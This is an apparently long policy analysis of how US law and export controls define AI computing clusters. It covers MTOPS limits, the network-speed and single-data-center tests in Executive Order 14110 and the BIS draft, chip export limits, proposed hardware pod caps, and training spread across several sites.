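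The limit for civilian buyers in these countries doubled about every 15 months between January 1996 and January 2002. In January 1996 it was 7,000 MTOPS, and the limit for military buyers was 2,000. By August 2000 the limit was 28,000 for everyone. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 in January 2002. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a license under the 1996 civilian limit.

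Officials set the limit mainly by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), industry expected eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. The government thought it couldn't control sales of such common machines, so it set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000 MTOPS. Yet a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that people ran on computers up to that limit. The president's report to Congress discussed only 22 applications and didn't assess how any of them would affect national security.

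Clusters then undermined the controls, which applied to individual computers, because a buyer could link many small, unlicensed machines into one system. By May 1999, a Commerce Department advisory committee knew of clusters built from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president would announce in August 2000. GAO's report includes photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at a research center in India, one of the countries the controls were meant to restrain. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people around the world, including in China and India, knew how to build such systems, although running one was harder than building it.

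GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective and that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid". The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored memory, internal wiring and the links between machines. At a 1997 meeting, experts from government, industry and academia had found that the performance of real systems varied by a factor of two relative to their MTOPS rating, and they expected the variation to grow.

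The alternatives also had problems. One was Linpack, a standard test of how fast a computer solves large sets of equations. But the result depended on the buyer's operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around any chosen test. Counting processors would have been simpler, but the industry didn't agree on what a processor was. Some experts suggested controlling any computer fast enough to join the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest machines, so that the limit would rise automatically as the technology improved. The same approach would suit AI clusters if someone kept a reliable list of them.

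The government stayed with theoretical peak but changed the formula. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second). MTOPS also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could do very quickly because manufacturers had added these operations for video and sound. This overstated a machine's ability to do scientific work by up to a factor of two, so the new formula counted only 64-bit floating-point operations. Much the same reasoning applies to AI chips, but under the rule BIS drafted for AI clusters in 2024, operations on short numbers could inflate the total almost ninefold.

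The new formula also roughly adjusted for the gap between theoretical and achieved speed. It multiplied the peak speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, by 0.9, and that of other processors by 0.3. BIS chose these weights from tests showing that vector machines came closer to their peak on important applications. The weights also let the government concentrate on specialized supercomputers and largely give up controlling clusters of ordinary parts. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS, which a vector machine reached at a 64-bit peak of 0.83 teraFLOPS and an ordinary cluster at 2.5. BIS took into account that China had already built large clusters from ordinary parts when it set this limit.

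GAO was still not satisfied, and reported in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that officials had not documented how they arrived at 0.75. Since 2002 the government had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer need a license at that threshold. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that a working group had compared data from government, industry, academia and intelligence agencies. GAO accepted that they had collected a lot of data but could not reconstruct the decision from their records.

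The order avoided the main mistake of the MTOPS years by measuring a whole cluster instead of each machine in it. An owner could no longer stay below the limit by buying smaller computers and linking them, as long as the linked computers legally counted as one cluster. But BIS still had to update its limits after replacing the MTOPS formula in 2006, and it raised the limit on adjusted peak performance again in 2016.

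Measuring 64-bit performance also no longer works well for AI chips. Even with the lower weight of 0.3, a single H100 would exceed the 2006 limit more than tenfold. Blackwell Ultra is a much faster AI chip, but Nvidia gave it only about 1.4 teraFLOPS of 64-bit capacity. With the same weight it would score 0.42, which is below a limit meant to cover the supercomputers of 2006.

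## Network speed and topology as a test

Calculating a cluster's theoretical peak performance requires deciding which machines belong to it. Executive Order 14110 based most of that decision on whether the machines were transitively connected at over 100 Gbit/s. "Transitively connected" has a quite precise meaning in graph theory, but the speed requirement is ambiguous because the order never specified what had to exceed 100 Gbit/s.

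### How one link splits or merges a cluster

To apply the test, an official could draw each machine as a point and draw a line between any two points joined by a link faster than the limit. Everything reachable from a given machine by following lines is one cluster. Machines usually connect through switches, devices that pass messages along, rather than directly to each other, so the drawing also needs points for the switches, which count as having no computing power. The speed of a chain of links is the speed of its slowest link.

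Suppose a data center has three halls, A, B and C. Each has a theoretical peak of 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second and 400 Gbit/s links among its machines. One cable joins A to B and another joins B to C. Which halls count as a single cluster depends on the speed of those two cables.

| Cable A–B | Cable B–C | Clusters under the order | Peak of the largest | Reaches 10^20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
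| 400 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | A with B; C alone | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 400 Gbit/s | 200 Gbit/s | A, B and C together | 1.8 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | A, B and C separately | 0.6 × 10^20 | No |

In the second row, A and C belong to the same cluster even though no cable runs between them. In the last row, the owner has nothing to report, although the site still has the same chips, which can perform 1.8 × 10^20 operations per second in total. The first and last rows differ only in the speed of one cable. Under the 300 Gbit/s limit in BIS's 2024 draft, the 200 Gbit/s cable would no longer count, and the second row would give the same result as the first.

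The drafters had good reason to include indirect connections, because no large network has a cable between every pair of machines and a law that required direct links would cover no large clusters. However, the test ignores the number of links. A single 400 Gbit/s cable makes two halls count as one cluster, while a thousand 100 Gbit/s cables do not, even though together they carry 250 times as much data.

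A single cable can still matter more than one might expect. Take the training of a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with one copy in each of two halls. If the gradient has a 16-bit number for each parameter, its size is:

405 × 10^9 × 16 bits ≈ 6,480 gigabits

Sending the data over one 400 Gbit/s cable takes about 16 seconds, just under the 20 seconds of a normal training round on Meta's cluster. One such cable might therefore be enough, provided the chips kept calculating during the transfer. A single 100 Gbit/s cable would take 65 seconds and would clearly delay training, but a thousand of them would take less than a tenth of a second. Counting two halls as one cluster because a single 400 Gbit/s cable joins them is therefore defensible, but counting them as separate when a thousand 100 Gbit/s cables join them is much harder to defend.

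A law could fix this by adding up the speeds of all the links between two groups of machines and comparing the total with the limit. The limit would then have to be far higher than 100 Gbit/s, because a dozen ordinary 10 Gbit/s cables together exceed that. Officials would also need a rule for drawing the groups, which the simple test does not require.

It is also unclear whether a link has to be in use to count. When an operator divides a site among several customers, software usually blocks traffic between their machines, although the cables and switches could carry it. If only permitted traffic counted, a cluster's legal size would change whenever the operator reassigned machines. Counting physical links is more stable and better suited to a rule about capacity. The order's text in the Federal Register uses the phrase "theoretical maximum" for computing speed but has no similar wording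 for the network.

### What has to exceed 100 Gbit/s

A typical eight-chip AI server has one 400 Gbit/s scale-out network port per chip. Its network speed is therefore 400 Gbit/s per port or per chip, and 3,200 Gbit/s for the whole machine. Both figures exceed the order's limit and BIS's, so the wording makes no difference for this server, though it does for others.

| Eight-chip server | Per port | Per chip | Per machine |
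|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ports of 400 Gbit/s | 400 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Eight ports of 200 Gbit/s | 200 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Eight ports of 100 Gbit/s | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| One shared port of 400 Gbit/s | 400 | 50 | 400 |

The server with eight 100 Gbit/s ports fails the order's test if speed is measured per port, because the order requires "over 100", but it passes easily if speed is measured per machine. The server with eight 200 Gbit/s ports passes the order's test on every reading in the table, but passes BIS's test only per machine. The server with one shared port passes both tests per port and per machine, but fails both per chip.

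The result also depends on whether bandwidth is counted in one direction or both. A 400 Gbit/s port can send and receive 400 Gbit/s at the same time, and chip makers often advertise the sum of the two for the links between chips. By that count, a 200 Gbit/s port carries 400 Gbit/s and passes BIS's test.

Port speeds also reveal little about what happens when all the machines communicate at once. For that, engineers use bisection bandwidth. They divide the machines into two equal halves, choosing the division that cuts the least network capacity, and add up the speeds of the links that cross it. In a network of 1,000 of the typical servers, each half has 500. If the switches can carry everything the servers send, the bisection bandwidth is:

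500 × 3,200 Gbit/s = 1,600,000 Gbit/s

That is 400 Gbit/s for each chip in one half. But switches and long cables are expensive, so some builders install only a quarter of the capacity between groups of racks. This could reduce the bisection bandwidth to 400,000 Gbit/s, or 100 Gbit/s per chip. Every port would still run at 400 Gbit/s, but a regulator who measured each chip's share across the narrowest cut would conclude that the network failed the order's test.

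Bisection bandwidth is a better measure than port speed of what matters for joint training, but it would be awkward to use in a law. An official would need the full wiring plan, and for an irregular network, finding the narrowest division is a hard computation. The measure is also easy to distort. Suppose an owner joins two of these 1,000-server networks with one 400 Gbit/s cable. The narrowest even split now runs between the two networks, so the combined network has a bisection bandwidth of only 400 Gbit/s, although each network still has 1,600,000 Gbit/s on its own. A workable rule would have to be based on the largest well-connected part of a site instead of the whole site.

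The order also leaves the type of network unclear. "Data center networking" normally means the scale-out network, but the phrase might also cover the scale-up links within a rack. BIS's draft in the Federal Register didn't settle this, because its explanation refers only to "networking" while the proposed legal text keeps "data center networking". The distinction mattered little when scale-up links joined only eight chips. But at Rubin's 4-bit speed, one of Nvidia's planned 1,152-chip groups would reach about 40 percent of the order's threshold without a scale-out network.

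The drafters probably meant the speed of a port. Standard network ports run at 100, 200, 400 or 800 Gbit/s, so "over 100" excludes the slowest of these, and BIS's 300 separates 200 Gbit/s ports from 400 Gbit/s ports. A limit of 300 per machine would make little sense, because even an eight-chip server with one 100 Gbit/s port per chip has 800 Gbit/s in total. BIS may also have wanted to separate two generations of hardware, since Nvidia's A100 servers used 200 Gbit/s ports and its H100 servers used 400 Gbit/s ports. These intentions are inferred from the numbers.

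On the per-port reading, the network test excludes almost no modern cluster built for training. Even the modest 504-chip cluster described earlier has 400 Gbit/s per chip. The test would mostly affect older equipment, links between halls, and general-purpose cloud halls with slower ports.

### The 600-gigabyte limit on exported chips

The US government had already tried a limit on connection speed, in its controls on selling AI chips to China. The limit appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule of October 2022. It required a license for any chip that met two conditions:

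- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was at least 4,800.

BIS defined the first condition far more carefully than the order's drafters defined theirs a year later. An exporter had to add up the speeds of all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding connections to its working memory. If the manufacturer published several figures, the highest one counted. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the speed, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by setting a fast chip to run below that speed before shipping it.

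Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and its 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gave a score of 4,992. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a substitute, the A800. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, a distributor's specifications listed the A800 at 400 gigabytes per second. An Nvidia spokesperson said the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", which closely matches the rule's wording.

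Nvidia later did the same with the H100. The slower version, the H800, had about half the connection speed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. Nvidia wouldn't disclose the exact differences, but confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the chip.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), that connection speed would no longer determine which chips needed a license. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the original rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the connection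 speed condition.

From then on, a data-center chip with a score of 4,800 needed a license no matter how slow its connections were. BIS also added a test of performance density, which divides the score by the area of the chip's processing silicon, because buyers could otherwise have assembled the same computing power from more small chips. A chip with a score of 1,600 needed a license if its density was at least 5.92 per square millimeter.

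Even the careful 2022 definition confused people. One commenter asked BIS to explain how to calculate the transfer rate. BIS replied that it was keeping the transfer-rate condition and clarifying the notes, but the new criteria in the same document omit it.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could escape it by failing one, and slower connections were the smaller sacrifice. The order's cluster test had the same structure, so an owner whose machines failed any one of its three conditions did not have to report them. Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, 13 days after BIS announced that it was dropping connection speed from the chip rule.

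The episode is weaker evidence against network tests in general. The 600-gigabyte-per-second limit applied to the combined connections of a single chip, most of which belong to the scale-up network. It didn't restrict how many chips a buyer could join over a scale-out network, and BIS confirmed in 2023 that it had never meant the controls to cover routers and switches. An A800 still exchanged 3,200 gigabits per second, counting both directions, which is 32 times the order's 100 Gbit/s threshold. Chinese companies could train well with a third less speed in the scale-up network, but this doesn't show that they could have managed with 100 Gbit/s ports in the scale-out network.

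Nvidia kept a large market by selling a slower chip in China, and its customers there had to accept that chip or look elsewhere. A company that slows the network in its own cluster slows every training run it does there. Few owners would accept a slowdown like the one in the Llama 3.1 405B simulation just to avoid a quarterly email to BIS, although some might to avoid needing a license.

But the owner in the three-hall example could keep each cable between halls at 100 Gbit/s and install many of them, without slowing the rest of the network. This would require some extra equipment but might slow training very little, so the order's test is most vulnerable at the boundaries between groups of machines. Officials can, however, question the owner of each cluster because it is a separate project, unlike the A800, which Nvidia could sell by the thousand. A rule requiring owners to report every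 group of machines at a site, including those below the limit, would easily reveal the three-hall arrangement.

Fixed speed limits also become outdated. The export list that BIS amended in 2022 still had an older entry for equipment that connects computers at more than 80 megabytes per second (0.64 Gbit/s). One port on a current AI server is 625 times as fast as that limit.

### Limits on the shape of a network

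A law could define a cluster by how many chips can work together closely and how much data can leave the group, instead of by a minimum link speed. O'Gara and colleagues discuss several ways to build limits on these quantities into the hardware. They propose such limits for situations where the risk is high enough to justify preventing unauthorized people from assembling large training clusters.

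The most direct option is to cap the number of chips in a fast domain, a group of chips joined by scale-up links. Larger fast domains make it easier to train large models because they keep more of the time-sensitive communication on the fastest links. An inspector could count the chips in a rack fairly easily. But the largest clusters consist of many small fast domains joined by a scale-out network, so a cap of 72 chips per domain would allow a site with 1,400 racks and more than 100,000 chips. Regulators would also have to keep updating the cap as chip makers enlarge their fast domains.

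A fixed pod also restricts the scale-out network. The manufacturer assembles a set of chips that communicate quickly with each other but have only a narrow connection to anything outside. Each chip accepts only the other chips in its pod and stops working if it detects that someone has added chips or altered its built-in software. O'Gara and colleagues credit this idea to earlier work led by Gabriel Kulp. A buyer can own many pods but can't easily combine them for one large training run.

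A pod of 1,024 chips with ordinary ports has about 410,000 Gbit/s in total. Even if its outside connection were limited to 400 Gbit/s, a severe restriction by normal standards, it could still send a full gradient for the 405-billion-parameter model in 16 seconds. At 10 Gbit/s the transfer would take 11 minutes, which allows about 130 exchanges a day, compared with more than 4,000 on Meta's cluster. At 1 Gbit/s it would take almost two hours.

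A pod that only answers users' questions needs far less network capacity. A 700-word answer is about 4,000 bytes of text, so a 10 Gbit/s connection could carry some 300,000 of them every second. A test based on network speed can therefore help distinguish a site that trains models from one that only runs them, which a test based on chips or operations per second can't do. However, images and video need much more capacity, as does work that draws on large stores of data outside the pod.

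With an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity, which other chips check before exchanging data with it. The chips limit either the number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can authorize a change to the limit. They check the cap periodically and reduce their communication if the regulator has lowered it. A company with permission for a larger project could therefore receive a higher cap and keep its hardware, whereas with fixed pods it would probably have to buy different equipment.

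A reporting rule could use the total bandwidth leaving a pod as its test, without requiring special chips. Pods with outside connections below a stated total would count as separate clusters, and pods above it would count together. Because the owner would have to add up all the connections, using a thousand slow cables would not get around the limit. The test would still depend on choosing a good limit. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right pod size and bandwidth as an open research question, and the answer changes as developers find ways to train over slower connections, including between distant sites.

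Data centers use different layouts and suppliers, and not every network divides into clear pods. Google, for instance, connects each of its TPUs directly to its neighbors in a large grid, with no obvious boundary for any smaller group. A rule based on racks and switches might fit one company's design but make little sense for another's.

O'Gara and colleagues expect replacing broken parts to be hardest with fixed pods. Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips works out at about 80 failures a day. If even one failure in ten required a new chip, someone would have to approve eight changes a day to the lists of permitted members. Replacement is easier under an adjustable cap because the number of connected chips stays the same.

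Regulators would also need a reliable way to find out how the machines are connected. Operators' existing cluster-management software can produce a detailed map, which may be enough when the owner cooperates. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a government could rely on the map when the owner does not cooperate, since the owner controls the software. Switches and network cards could not easily replace the software, because each has information only about the devices attached to it, and transitive connection is a property of the entire network.

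One proposal is to encrypt all the traffic that leaves each high-performance chip. Chips could then communicate only if they had the right keys, and whoever issued the keys could limit how many chips were connected. Developers might welcome the encryption anyway, since it would make their models harder to steal. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor, but encrypting the direct links between chips would probably require additional hardware. Chips already in data centers would therefore remain outside the scheme, possibly for years.

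Without such hardware, officials would have to rely on wiring plans and inspections, because satellite images don't show the cables inside a building. A technician can move a cable or change a port's speed in minutes, so an inspection shows only how the machines were connected on the day of the visit. The inventory that MIRI proposed in 2024, which included the connections between chips, would at least give inspectors a record to compare with what they found.

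## Co-location: one building, one campus or several linked sites

A network test alone would count machines a thousand kilometers apart as one cluster if a fast enough cable joined them. Executive Order 14110 ruled this out by counting only machines in a single data center. BIS dropped that condition in its 2024 draft. An export rule uses a fixed volume of space, and a 2026 Senate bill groups neighboring sites that share an owner or operator. The choice of location rule has become more important since 2023 because companies now train models across several buildings and have begun to link campuses in different states.

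### What counts as a single data center

Executive Order 14110 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023) does not define "datacenter", so the word could mean a building, a whole campus, or one tenant's hall in a shared building.

Companies also use "data center" loosely. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Prometheus, a Meta cluster in New Albany, Ohio, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The paper places the cluster in Meta's New Albany "data center", but also refers to the several "data center buildings" and quickly erected structures it occupies. Under the order, Prometheus would be one cluster if "data center" means a campus, and several if it means a building.

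The campus reading fits the order's purpose better, since all the buildings on a campus can work on the same training run. However, a single building is easier to identify, because the edge of a campus becomes debatable once the company buys the land across the road.

Many landlords rent space in one building to several companies, whose machines are then in a single data center on any ordinary reading. Unrelated tenants' machines usually still count as separate clusters under the network test, because each tenant has its own network. But landlords commonly sell connections between tenants, and one fast cable could join two companies' machines into a cluster that neither company possesses as a whole.

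### What happens without the single-data-center condition

BIS's draft, as printed in the Federal Register, still refers to "data center networking". The deletion changed little if that phrase covers only the cables inside a data center, but if it also covers cables between data centers, all of a cloud company's data centers could count as one cluster.

Microsoft has connected its Atlanta site to the one in Wisconsin, to its older AI supercomputers and to the rest of its Azure cloud worldwide. These links could easily exceed BIS's limit of 300 Gbit/s. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) assumes that each channel on a long-distance fiber carries 800 Gbit/s and that a pair of fibers has 64 channels. Microsoft's vocabulary supports both readings of the draft. The company calls its long-distance network a wide-area network, as distinct from the scale-out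 network inside a data center, but also describes it as an extension of the scale-out network.

If the whole fleet counted as one cluster, the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would no longer separate large sites from small ones. Each big cloud company would have one cluster, permanently above the threshold, and even a small server room would belong to it. Companies also wouldn't know what to report when they built a new site, because the draft required a report for acquiring or developing a cluster, and a new site might count as development or as an addition to a cluster the company already had. Rival companies' sites could even count as one cluster if a fast link joined their networks, since the draft set no condition about ownership.

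BIS would probably have rejected this reading, because the order called for the location of each cluster and a worldwide cluster has no useful location. But the narrow reading leaves out linked campuses, the main thing that dropping the condition could have added.

### A fixed volume of space

US export controls define a supercomputer without mentioning buildings at all. BIS uses the definition to restrict sales of chips and other equipment for supercomputers in China and some other countries. It covers any computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". That is about 1,180 cubic meters. BIS explains the figure with an example of a rack that measures 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet:

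4 × 4 × 6.5 = 104 cubic feet per rack

41,600 ÷ 104 = 400 racks

400 × 16 = 6,400 square feet of floor

The floor area equals that of a square with sides of about 24 meters. The envelope can include empty space between racks and extend over adjacent floors, so a two-story layout like Microsoft's doesn't split a system in two. BIS defines a system as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function". Two unrelated tenants in the same 6,400 square feet would therefore have two systems, even if a cable connected them.

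An inspector can measure a volume without knowing where the property line is or what the owner calls a data center. But whether a cluster qualifies then depends on how tightly the owner packs the chips. About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, and they qualify if they fit inside the envelope but might not if they are spread through a much larger hall. Denser hardware also fits more computing power into the envelope. At 72 chips per rack, 400 racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips would have a peak of 1.15 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, so a cluster above the order's threshold would fit in this fairly small space.

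The number formats suit AI chips less well. The same 400 racks filled with Blackwell Ultra chips would reach only about 40 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, so they could qualify only under the 32-bit limit. A law on AI clusters could keep the envelope but measure performance in a different number format.

A more basic limitation is that the volume is unrelated to the size of the whole site. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips contains many such volumes, and the definition doesn't settle whether it has one enormous supercomputer or dozens of smaller ones. The ambiguity hardly matters for export controls, because an exporter only needs to know whether the customer has a supercomputer, but it matters a lot for a law that requires knowing the total computing power of each cluster.

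### Connected sites under common control

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. It defines an AI data center as all the buildings, equipment and other stationary items that meet three conditions:

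- They are on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites".
- The same entity owns or operates them, or entities under common control do.
- They develop or run AI models at scale, or exceed a limit on electrical power and have certain equipment for dense hardware.

This wording works well for a campus. Two neighboring buildings count as one data center even if a road separates them or each belongs to a different subsidiary of the same company.

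"Otherwise connected" is much less clear. After "contiguous" and "adjacent", it most naturally means some other physical connection, such as a strip of land or a shared power supply. On its own, the phrase could also cover a fiber link across several states. The bill's reporting duties support the physical reading, because the Energy Department would have to report the noise levels, water use and fence-line air quality of each data center. Linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia would not share a single noise level or fence line.

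The control condition applies whether a site has one occupant or several. In a shared building, the landlord owns the structure and each tenant operates its own racks. The landlord's ownership might be enough to make the whole building count as one data center, even though the tenants are unrelated.

### The four definitions applied to four cases

The table assumes that each company connects its own machines with links faster than 300 Gbit/s, that the three tenants are unrelated and have separate networks, and that the rented halls are in different cities.

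| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS draft | Supercomputer definition | S. 4214 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one campus | One cluster if a data center is a campus, two if it is a building | One | Separate, because the envelope is too small for both | One |
| Two campuses joined by dedicated fiber | Two | One if the fiber is "data center networking", otherwise two | Separate | Two, unless fiber makes them "connected" |
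| One building with three tenants | Three | Three | Three | Probably one, through the landlord |
| One company's halls rented from different landlords | One per building | One if the fiber is "data center networking", otherwise one per building | Separate | One per site, unless fiber makes them "connected" |

If the purpose is to find machines that can work together on one task, the best count is one cluster for the campus, one for the linked campuses, three for the shared building and one for the rented halls. Only the broad reading of BIS's draft gives all four counts, because it treats everything a company has connected as a single cluster. The order gives the best count for the shared building but splits the linked campuses and the rented halls into separate clusters.

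Companies already sell clusters that span more than one data center. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a WhiteFibre product that joins two data centers 83 km apart and presents them to customers as one logical cluster. QTS, a data center company, owns both buildings, and another firm, Zayo, supplies the 12 strands of fiber between them. Under the order, WhiteFibre would have had two clusters, although the product is useful because customers can treat them as one.

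### How far apart the machines can be

Training across distant sites is slowed by the time signals take to travel and the time a limited connection takes to carry the data. Epoch AI estimated both delays for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern US. Each site would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber would link them. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each round of training would take about 4.8 seconds. Epoch wanted the sites to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second, so that the exchange would add at most 5 percent to the training time.

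A signal in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so the trip around the network takes:

4,800 km × 5 microseconds = 24 milliseconds

With 16 bits per parameter and a connection of 6 million Gbit/s between neighboring sites, sending the gradient takes:

72 × 10^12 × 16 bits ÷ (6 × 10^15 bits per second) = 192 milliseconds

The total is just under the limit. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take only about five days longer. The connection would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch estimates that the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

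In this theoretical calculation, the smallest of the 23 sites would have about 110,000 Blackwell chips, enough to reach almost three times the order's threshold at 16 bits. Under a single-site definition, the government would have received reports on 23 clusters, with nothing to indicate that they were training one model.

Google DeepMind has tried to reduce the amount of data sent between sites instead of building faster links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. With 16-bit numbers, the model's full gradient is 192 gigabits and would take 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbit/s, far too long to repeat after every training step.

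*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others. The method divides the model into 24 pieces. At each step, a central program collects one piece from the groups, combines their versions and sends the result back while training continues. For a 12-billion-parameter model, a piece would take about 1.6 seconds to send at 5 Gbit/s. The central program can proceed even if only one group has sent its version, so a breakdown in one group doesn't stop the others.

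Links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s are far below both the order's threshold and BIS's. The four regions would be four clusters under either text, so BIS's decision to drop the single-data-center condition makes no difference to this kind of training. A law meant to cover it would need a criterion other than network speed to treat the sites as one cluster.

Whether the method works for the largest models is still uncertain. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that it matched ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion parameters, and they used thousands of real chips to simulate failures among millions. The announcement's comparison also somewhat favors the new method. In a simulation with frequent failures, it gives productive time as 88 percent for the new method and 27 percent for ordinary training, but the paper's figure for ordinary training is 58 percent if the system can drop failed chips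 and continue.

### The largest runs across several sites

Meta has shown that neighboring buildings can train a frontier model together. Lee and colleagues report that the first phase of Meta's Prometheus cluster trained its Muse models, and that more than 85 percent of the time in the main stage of training was productive. The cluster now has hundreds of thousands of chips, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million.

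Publicly reported training runs over long distances are much smaller. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips, split evenly between two data centers roughly 1,000 km apart. The chips ran at over 96 percent of the speed of the same number in one data center. If they were H100s, their combined peak performance was about 3 percent of the order's threshold.

Google has probably gone further. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple campuses, and SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, has described high-bandwidth fiber upgrades at Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska that are about 15 to 50 miles apart. Google's first Gemini model was trained across several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, but it isn't clear how many or how far apart they were.

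Microsoft's two Fairwater sites are farther apart, at roughly 700 miles according to GeekWire. In its November 2025 announcement, Microsoft said the connection would let the sites train new models together, but did not name any model already trained this way.

### Why developers still build large campuses

Developers still have good reasons to keep their chips close together. Microsoft arranged the racks at Fairwater on two floors to shorten the cables, because signal travel time had become a bottleneck. Epoch AI points out that long links add places where a run can fail, and that coordinating several sites makes it harder to schedule work and save progress. A company also needs permits and skilled workers at each site.

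A single campus is also safer if training methods change. It can run any method that works across distant sites, and it could also run a new method that might need more communication than distant sites can support. Crusoe, a data center developer, has designed a campus in Wyoming that could eventually reach 10 gigawatts, as much as the 23 sites in Epoch's example combined.

Microsoft and others spread their computing across sites mainly because land and power are short in any one place. Epoch AI expects companies to develop the largest sites they can and to link them only when they have no better option. It also thinks a frontier training run on computers scattered across the internet is unlikely this decade. That kind of training is growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch doubts that the groups behind it can gather enough chips.

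For the next few years, a definition based on one campus should still cover most of the largest facilities, but it will be a less reliable measure of how much computing power a developer can use for one model. This is partly because developers now use much of their computing power to generate practice data and let models attempt tasks. That work requires less communication than the main stage of training, so it is easier to spread across sites.

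### Adding sites together

If a law counts each site separately, an owner can stay below the threshold by dividing capacity among sites. Lawmakers can address this with an aggregation rule, which adds together the capacity of sites with common ownership, control or workload.

Ownership is the easiest to check, because property and company records usually show it. But the law has to specify whether it means ownership of the land, the building or the chips. A company that rents all its data halls may still own every chip inside them. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the computers. Adding up everything Amazon owns would combine New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, with sites that serve thousands of unrelated customers.

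A control rule can reach subsidiaries and companies that operate sites for someone else. S. 4214 uses the word "control" without defining it, but BIS has a detailed test in its rules on exports of encryption. Under those rules, a foreign company counts as a US company's subsidiary if any of the following is true:

- The US company owns or controls at least 25 percent of the voting shares, and nobody else has as much.
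- The US company operates the business under an exclusive management contract.
- The two companies' boards have most of the foreign company's directors in common.
- The US company can appoint most of the directors, or the chief operating officer.

The management contract is especially relevant to data centers, where the operator is often not the owner. But a test of corporate control doesn't identify who chooses which computing jobs run. At New Carlisle, for example, it would identify Amazon rather than Anthropic. A law on AI clusters could add another test, such as the right to choose the jobs that run on most of the chips.

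A workload rule counts all machines working on the same model as one cluster, wherever they are and whoever owns them. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of a computing cluster and resembles BIS's definition of a system. But workloads can change from day to day, and only the companies involved can easily see them. It is also hard to say where one workload ends. Microsoft counts the generation of synthetic data as part of modern training, so it is unclear whether a site that only produces data for a new model belongs to the same cluster as the site that trains it.

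The law could instead define a cluster by whether its sites are able to work together, which changes less often. But if Google DeepMind's method succeeds with larger models, almost any two AI sites with ordinary connections could work together, and all of a company's AI sites would again count as one cluster.

Combining control and workload would avoid the worst of these problems. The law would add sites together only if the same company controlled them and had used them to work on the same model during, say, the past year. Linked campuses and rented halls that met both conditions would count together, while unrelated tenants would be counted separately. Companies would still report the location and capacity of each site.

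Officials would have to rely on companies to disclose shared workloads, but they could sometimes check the answers against evidence of physical links, since dedicated fiber requires permits and large contracts. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. Training with Decoupled DiLoCo would leave much less of this evidence, because it can use the connections that data centers already have.

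## Facility power draw

A law can also define a large site by its power draw. Satellite images easily show a substation and cooling towers, but not the cables inside a building. Lawmakers already measure data centers in megawatts (MW) far more often than in operations per second, though mostly to manage electricity, permits or security rather than AI.

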